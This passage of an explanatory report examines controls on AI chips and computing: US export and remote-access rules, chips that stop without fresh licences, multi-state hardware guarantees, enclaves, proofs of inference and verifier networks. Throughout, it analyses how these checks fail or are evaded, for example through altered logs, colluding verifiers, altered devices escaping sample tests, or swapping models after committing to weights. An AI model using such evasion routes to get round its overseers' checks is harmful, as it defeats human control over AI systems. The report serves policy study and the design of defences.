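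- The host country's government must give Washington assurances about how the chips will be used.
- The applicant must describe its physical security, its cybersecurity and its staff's access to the machines, and list current and potential customers unless the law prevents it.
- Every six months, an approved data centre must report its stock of chips, its customers and what they use the computing for.
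- Officials may inspect the site, and can require it to refuse large amounts of computing to particular companies or countries.

Under a 2025 amendment, some applicants were also asked how they would prove that chips had not left the country. One suggested method was to time a chip's responses to secure servers nearby, since a distant chip cannot respond as quickly.

That amendment belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips issued in the Biden administration's last days. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026. During those 18 months, companies planning data centres had to work out which parts still mattered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty even about earlier guidance that the rule had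 absorbed.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in another country. The bureau said in a 2009 opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that cloud computing fell outside export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill on remote access meant to close this gap.

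The bureau acted under its existing powers on 19 November. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that the shipper knows will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. Existing services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Ordinary recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

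"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. It applies to one data centre or to several that share work as a single system. A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected centres would apparently stay under the limit. It would find it hard to train one large model across those centres, but could run a copy of a finished model at each.

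The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule is already in force, but anyone can comment on it until 19 January.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia rents 1,000 H200s to a firm registered in Singapore and later learns that the firm's ultimate parent is Chinese. The cloud company can close the account within minutes. If the Chinese group owned the chips and kept them in its own building, American officials would have to ask Malaysia to seize them.

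However, only the cloud company can close the account. If it doesn't, the US government can punish it, mainly by blocking its future chips. That threat is serious for a company that buys new chips every year, but much weaker for one that has already bought all it needs.

The cloud company also has to find out who owns its customer. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely true, so the company cannot safely ignore warning signs. The bureau expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip manufacturers to investigate direct and indirect ownership. But a customer can hide its owners behind a chain of companies or rent through a middleman. A careful operator may refuse every customer with a complicated ownership structure, including innocent firms that have no way to appeal.

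A data centre operator's records matter as much as its ability to cut customers off, because without them nobody can reconstruct who used which chips. But the operator writes the records and loses rent if it reports a large customer. DigiNotar's logs became useless when an intruder altered them, and a dishonest operator could alter its own more easily. Reporting also reduces customers' privacy. A hospital that rents computing from an approved data centre may find its name and a description of its work in a half-yearly report to a foreign government. Some researchers want the chips themselves to check for a valid licence, which would reduce the dependence on operators' honesty.

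Operators have to rely on a bureau whose interpretation of the law has changed. Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier data centre projects. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when it rented chips to Chinese customers cannot be sure that officials won't take action against it.

### Payments tied to licences

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling some less powerful AI chips in China, in return for export licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%, and defended the deal by calling Nvidia's chip, the H20, obsolete. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that the money could reduce the national debt and that other industries might follow the model.

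Lawyers raised two objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down under that ban a harbour charge that exporters paid according to the value of their cargo rather than the services they used. The 2018 export-control law also prohibits fees for considering a licence application. The administration's best reply is that the companies agreed to pay, but this is a weak defence because they could not sell the chips without a licence. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

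The next arrangement had a firmer legal basis. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. Under a rule of 15 January 2026, officials review such sales case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sellers must vet the buyer, guard against misuse through remote access, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and certify that American customers have enough supply.

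Chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing. The day before the rule took effect, Trump, citing national security, put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of imported chips, including the H200, with exemptions for those staying in American data centres. The government could then collect its share as an import duty, which the Constitution allows. Critics can still argue that a duty on chips that enter the country only for testing before export is in effect an export tax.

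Either way, the government gains by approving a licence. On a $1 billion sale, a 25% share brings it $250 million. California and Illinois forbid AI auditors to charge fees that depend on the result, to prevent this kind of incentive. The comparison is a little unfair, because the money goes to the Treasury rather than to the officials who decide, and $250 million is tiny in the federal budget. A president who has publicly announced a deal probably puts more pressure on those officials than the revenue does.

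Officials have also used controls as leverage in negotiations with China. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. It suspended this rule six weeks later, in exchange for China suspending new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025)). The bureau has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Access to rare earths is also a security interest, so the deal may have been sensible. But exporters could not tell from it whether the bureau still considered these firms dangerous.

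### Can the bureau do the job?

In December 2024, a Senate subcommittee that investigated how American chips reached Russian weapons reported that the bureau's budget had barely grown since 2010 after inflation, and that the bureau relied too much on companies to police themselves. At the time, the bureau had about a dozen officers abroad to check on buyers worldwide. Congress has since given it more money, but it has also taken on the 1,000 extra applications from the chip factories and now licences for data centres.

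Some of the bureau's problems come from unclear rules rather than a shortage of staff. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the bureau to confirm that a rule requiring chip manufacturers to investigate their customers was still in force (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)). A manufacturer in Taiwan is unlikely to be certain about the rule if the committee's chairman had to ask.

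It is unclear how much the bureau decides for itself. Its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The Treasury had also led trade talks with China in 2025. The rule was strict, so there is no sign that the Treasury softened it to please Beijing. But a data centre that wants to know whether its approval will last has to follow the trade negotiations as well as the bureau's regulations.

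## Proposals to spread verification over several parties

Under the November 2026 rule on rented computing, one government decides who may use large numbers of advanced chips, and the cloud companies that earn the rent have to enforce its decision. Several research groups want to divide both jobs so that no company or state acting alone could grant access, withdraw it or fake the evidence for it. Some of the technology is already on sale, but there is no sign that anyone yet uses it to share control over access to AI.

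### Two keys out of three

Many of these designs use threshold approval, in which at least k of n parties must consent. Suppose that an AI chip obeys only signed permissions. If one institution holds the only signing key, and there is a 10% chance that somebody who would misuse the key gains control of it, the chance of abuse is 10%. Now suppose that three institutions hold a key each, with the same 10% risk, and that they fail independently. If two of the three must sign, an abuser needs at least two keys:

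3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three must sign, the chance of abuse falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%. But a bad key-holder can also refuse to sign, and under this rule one refusal blocks everything. The chance that at least one of the three is bad is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Under the two-of-three rule, two must refuse to block a decision, so the chance of a blockage is also 2.8%.

The benefit depends on the holders failing separately. A government with legal power over all three could compel them together. The table keeps each holder's total risk at 10% and varies how much of it comes from such a government.

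| Signatures needed | Abuse if all risk is separate | Abuse if half the risk is shared | Abuse if all risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only key | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the last column, the extra keys add no protection, because whoever controls one controls them all. The American committee that approves foreign chip buyers is close to this case, since all its members answer to the president. Giving ten American companies a key each would protect well against a thief who steals one key, but not against the Commerce Department, which could send orders to all ten.

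### Chips that stop without a fresh licence

Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an exported chip in an unknown, shielded building. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission:

1. Thousands of small security circuits, spread through the chip, start with a usage allowance of zero whenever the power comes on.
2. Each circuit produces a nonce, a number that it uses only once.
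3. The licensing authority signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance. When the allowance runs out, the circuit disables the part of the chip it guards.

The nonce stops an owner from reusing an old licence. The large number of circuits makes tampering harder, because a fault in any part of the chip would spoil the whole calculation. This design is only a proposal and would need new chips.

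A weaker version might work on chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests adding licences through an update to the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. A licence could cover a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing, and staff could carry it on a disk into a data centre with no internet connection. The paper's discussion of location checks expresses doubt that current chips could protect a private key from a physical attack.

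*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant in which chips regularly report their activity and lose some functions if nobody confirms receipt. In either case, the length of the licence determines how long a chip keeps running after the authority decides to cut off its owner. With 90-day licences, this is 45 days on average.

Such a chip has one key if a single authority controls it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes multiparty control, in which the chips for a training run would start only after every party had approved the job. This is the three-of-three rule, which carries a high risk of blockage.

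The US Congress is considering a simpler measure, the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to detect smuggling. It is one of three chip-security bills that negotiators may add to the annual defence bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, without putting it in writing, that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

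The bill covers where chips are but does not address whether they may run. It would let the Commerce Department choose the verification method, and the department could settle for "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that a company expecting auditors could move the evidence before they arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection has a precedent, since the breast implant maker PIP did much the same before TÜV Rheinland's visits.

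### Rules that several states must sign

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let a group of states control the rules inside a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign claims about the AI chip's work. It could confirm, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

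The guarantee processor could enforce rules too, and its makers could give the power to change them to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, outline a basic arrangement for states:

1. Each device leaves the factory with the public keys of the approvers, which would be major states or groups of states.
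2. The device accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them.
3. Every set of rules expires, perhaps after three months, and the device locks if it has not received a newer set.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union, and China rejects a new limit on training. The other two can keep every device running under the old rules, but they cannot impose the limit. Without the fourth step, China could threaten to let all the world's devices lock unless it got its way on some other matter. Even with the fourth step, any two of the three could refuse an extension until the third gave in. Requiring only one signature for an extension would prevent this, but a state could then publicly sign stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

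Decisions could instead require approval from k of the n states. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto, since the others could otherwise pass a rule that slows only the chips one country uses. But a veto is dangerous if a state has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, because that state could then block every repair and be the only one not bound by the rules.

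FlexHEG is still only a proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the devices "conceptual". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early versions may be less secure. Manufacturers would mostly build the full system into new chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which supports the idea, points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

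### Surveillance and coercion

A chip that needs permission to run gives whoever grants the permission power over the chip's owner. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's only way to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 was to write to the company. If the department had been the licensing authority for Anthropic's chips, it could have stopped the computers directly. A government could also demand reports on what each company computes and use them to watch critics or help a favoured competitor.

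Dalrymple (2025), who came up with the original FlexHEG concept, requires in *flexHEG* that the hardware have no covert surveillance channels. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that third parties should be able to check that a device works as its makers promised. Aarne and Petrie would put the system only in specialised AI chips, not in phones or personal computers. They also stress that owners would always know which claim they were proving and could refuse. That freedom is worth less if owners who refuse are denied their next licence.

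Aarne and Petrie suggest guarding against coercion by letting a chip accept a licence from any one of several major states. A user could then be shut down only if all of those states refused a licence. The same rule would make a dangerous user hard to stop, because one friendly government could keep that user's chips running. A second protection would let small clusters run anything and would permanently allow certain approved work, such as running models that have passed safety checks. They concede that this would be very hard to build into early versions.

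Their broadest reply is that governments which come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons will control chips anyway, and that FlexHEG would make this control more private and less dependent on one country. This is a better argument for devices that only verify than for devices that can also block, because receiving verified reports gives a state no new power to switch anything off. Aarne and Petrie also think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because if one side cheated, the other could abandon the limits at once.

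### One factory, many keys

Even when several states hold the keys to a device, a single company may design and manufacture it. A hidden flaw in the device would make all the keys useless at once, as would a government that could compel every holder. Aarne and Petrie note that the NSA has been suspected of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and they admit that a flaw in a physical enclosure could be even harder to find.

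They answer with open designs, foreign inspectors in the factories, and thorough tests on about one finished device in 1,000. If somebody slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that at least one would be among those tested is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

That protects fairly well against a state that wants to train a forbidden model on thousands of altered chips. But a thief who wants to copy a powerful model may need only one altered device, and the testers would have a 0.1% chance of picking it. Assigning devices to customers at random would help, since the thief could not be sure where the altered one would end up.

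Two rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor. Aarne and Petrie suppose, for illustration, that this might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10%. The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

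### Secure enclaves

Cloud companies already sell a simpler technology called a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. Outsiders check the signature using information from the chip's maker.

A regulator may want to test a model whose weights the developer will not hand over. The developer could load encrypted weights into an enclave, the regulator could load secret test questions, and the program inside could release only the score, so neither party would learn what the other had loaded. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that enclaves on AI chips did not yet cover jobs that use several chips at once, as large models do, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Anthropic and the testing company Irregular have published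 a design for running models in enclaves to protect both the weights and users' data.

Anyone who relies on an attestation trusts the chipmaker, because whoever controls the chipmaker's signing keys can forge attestations. The machine's operator may also attack it physically. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Fifteen of them build on technology that a major provider already has in production. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

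### Proving a claim without showing the weights

A cryptographic proof can show which model weights produced an answer without relying on the chipmaker's honesty. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. When the model produces an answer, the developer's computers also produce a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof, so a developer gains nothing by bribing one auditor. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", the checker learns only that the claim is true.

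*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents such a proof for audits. The auditor first decides how to score the model, the developer then commits to the model's weights, and the auditor chooses the test questions last, so the developer cannot prepare a special model that does well on them. The developer could still give customers a different model afterwards, so somebody would also have to check the answers customers receive against the same commitment.

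The available systems are research prototypes. Text length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and model size in parameters, which are the model's individual weights.

| System | Size of model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | A prompt and whole reply of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, about 16 billion of them active for each token | Usually one token, after a passage of up to 1,024 | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |
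| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | A score on 512 tokens of test material | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Seal, Then Sample | 70 billion | 5 of the 163 parts of a calculation on at most 8 tokens | 21 minutes, after many hours of preparation |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because the systems ran on different machines and prove different things. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) does not rank the ones it measured.

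Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that proving an answer takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. An auditor could check 10,000 answers of that length for $640. A company that proved a billion of them would pay $64 million each day if it did so daily, so proofs are affordable for spot checks but not for every answer.

Sable also does not hide the weights completely. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable suits models that are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights, but it covers shorter passages and does not show whether the developer cut a reply short.

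The proofs also cover only a simplified version of the model, because they need exact whole numbers. Ordinary AI models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly between machines. Sable's whole-number version of one model picked the same next token as the original 86% of the time. A developer would have to offer customers the simplified version for the proofs to cover the model they use.

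Checking only part of each calculation also saves money. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the operator commits to all 163 parts and then proves two fixed parts and three random ones. Checking any part would expose an operator that secretly used a different model throughout. An operator that falsified only one part, other than the two fixed ones, would have about a 2% chance of getting caught on each answer, but an 85% chance over 100 such answers. The surprise checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat relied on the same principle.

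*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also reveals only a small part of the calculation. The method takes milliseconds on a model with 7 billion parameters, while a full proof with an older system took more than six minutes. The revealed part includes some of the weights, which the developer of a secret model might not accept.

### A public register of permits

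Proofs can show which model produced an answer, but not whether anybody had permission to use it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes digital permits that hospitals, insurers and regulators could check automatically. Each permit would cover one AI system, in one place, for one purpose. The system would have to reach a minimum score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each of risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control and quality of records. The permit would carry an expiry date and a fingerprint of the evidence behind it. Withdrawals would appear in transparency logs, so no authority could secretly cancel one customer's permit.

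This system exists only as a description, and part of that description needs work. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet requires a high score for approval. Read literally, this would favour dangerous systems, so he presumably means a higher score to indicate lower risk.

The rule for withdrawals is a more serious problem. Insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators could each end a permit alone. That removes a dangerous system quickly, but it is the opposite of threshold approval. If five bodies can each cancel a permit, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, there is a 41% chance that at least one could cancel it for bad reasons. Requiring two of the five to agree would lower this to about 8%.

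Saparning also claims that fingerprints would expose fake audits. They would expose an audit report that somebody altered after filing it, but a report that was false from the beginning would still have a valid fingerprint, just as Fina's certificates for Cloudflare's address had valid signatures.

He expects legislators to write his thresholds into law and the certifier to earn "economic rents", and he presents both as advantages. American law entrenched the credit rating agencies in much the same way. A public register could avoid some of this entrenchment if several competing bodies could issue permits in the same format.

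*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) presents a proof of concept that divides the evidence for each decision among separate sources. Before an AI agent can take a risky step, such as deploying new software, it must collect signed statements from these sources. One source might confirm that the software passed its tests, and another that two people reviewed it. Each statement applies only to that request and soon expires. A central hub checks the signatures, applies fixed rules and refuses the request if anything is missing.

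An access programme could treat applicants similarly. For the security engineer in a hospital group, the employer could confirm the job, a professional body could confirm the qualifications, and the network's owner could confirm the permission to test. No single signer could fabricate the whole application. But a signature proves only that the source made the statement, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges. Whoever runs the hub could also still refuse to act on good evidence.

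### Networks of paid verifiers

A network could let anyone apply to be a verifier and pay those who do the job well, instead of naming a few official verifiers. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network for checking the written reasoning of AI models. Participants deposit digital tokens as a stake. The system splits a piece of reasoning into small steps and sends each to a panel. Ordinary programs check calculations, language models check simple logic, and human experts take the hardest questions.

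The system draws each panel at random, though participants with larger stakes are more likely to be chosen. Members submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so they cannot copy one another. A step passes if members holding about two thirds of the panel's stake approve it. The system pays honest verifiers, takes tokens from those who vote wrongly, and records the results on a public ledger.

In tests, the network's judgements were right 72.4% of the time, 4 to 18% better than the alternatives. Huang and colleagues report that it withstood the corruption of 20% of its participants, and they give a mathematical guarantee for up to 30%. These results are useful for a prototype, but a regulator that was wrong in more than a quarter of its cases would soon lose the public's trust. The tests also concerned reasoning, not decisions about who should have access to a model.

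The guarantee depends on assumptions about the participants. Huang and colleagues assume that none of the programs or language models is malicious, that at most 10% of the human experts are, and that an honest expert is wrong 30% of the time. At that limit, an expert votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Suppose five experts with equal stakes vote independently on a step, so four must approve it. They would approve a faulty step only 7% of the time, but they would also reject a sound one 61% of the time. A high threshold prevents bad approvals but also causes many bad refusals, as it does with three keys. The effect on a whole piece of reasoning would be smaller, since experts handle only 5 to 10% of the steps.

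Verifiers may also collude. Sealed votes don't stop members from agreeing beforehand how to vote, and a rich participant can buy a large stake through several accounts. A participant with more than about a third of a panel's stake could block any approval, and one with two thirds could approve anything. Language models may fail together even without colluding, because many have similar training and make similar mistakes.

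Huang and colleagues reply that random panels make collusion difficult and that dishonest verifiers lose money on average. These safeguards work while honest members are in the majority. If colluders control the vote, the system treats their answer as correct and fines the honest members. A developer waiting for approval of a valuable model might also offer a verifier far more than the stake the verifier would lose, just as factories in Gujarat could offer their auditors future business.

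### What no proof can settle

A proof can confirm a calculation, but many decisions about access depend on how much risk people will accept. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) compares two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both find it 94% accurate. The first introduced it in randomly chosen cases, recorded when doctors disagreed with it and watched for changes in its errors. The second has only the accuracy figure. A cryptographic proof could confirm both figures, but only the first hospital would have good grounds for saying that the model helps its patients.

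The same limit applies to the earlier example of two auditors who disagree about a model's filters. Proofs could confirm both measurements, but the regulator would still have to decide whether the filters are good enough.

A chip has even less information, because the guarantee processor can check only the calculation, not whether a hospital or a criminal will use the result. Aarne and Petrie accept that rules inside a chip may never catch such misuse. They would have the chips block a few clearly dangerous kinds of training, and have people judge other powerful models by examining verified test results.
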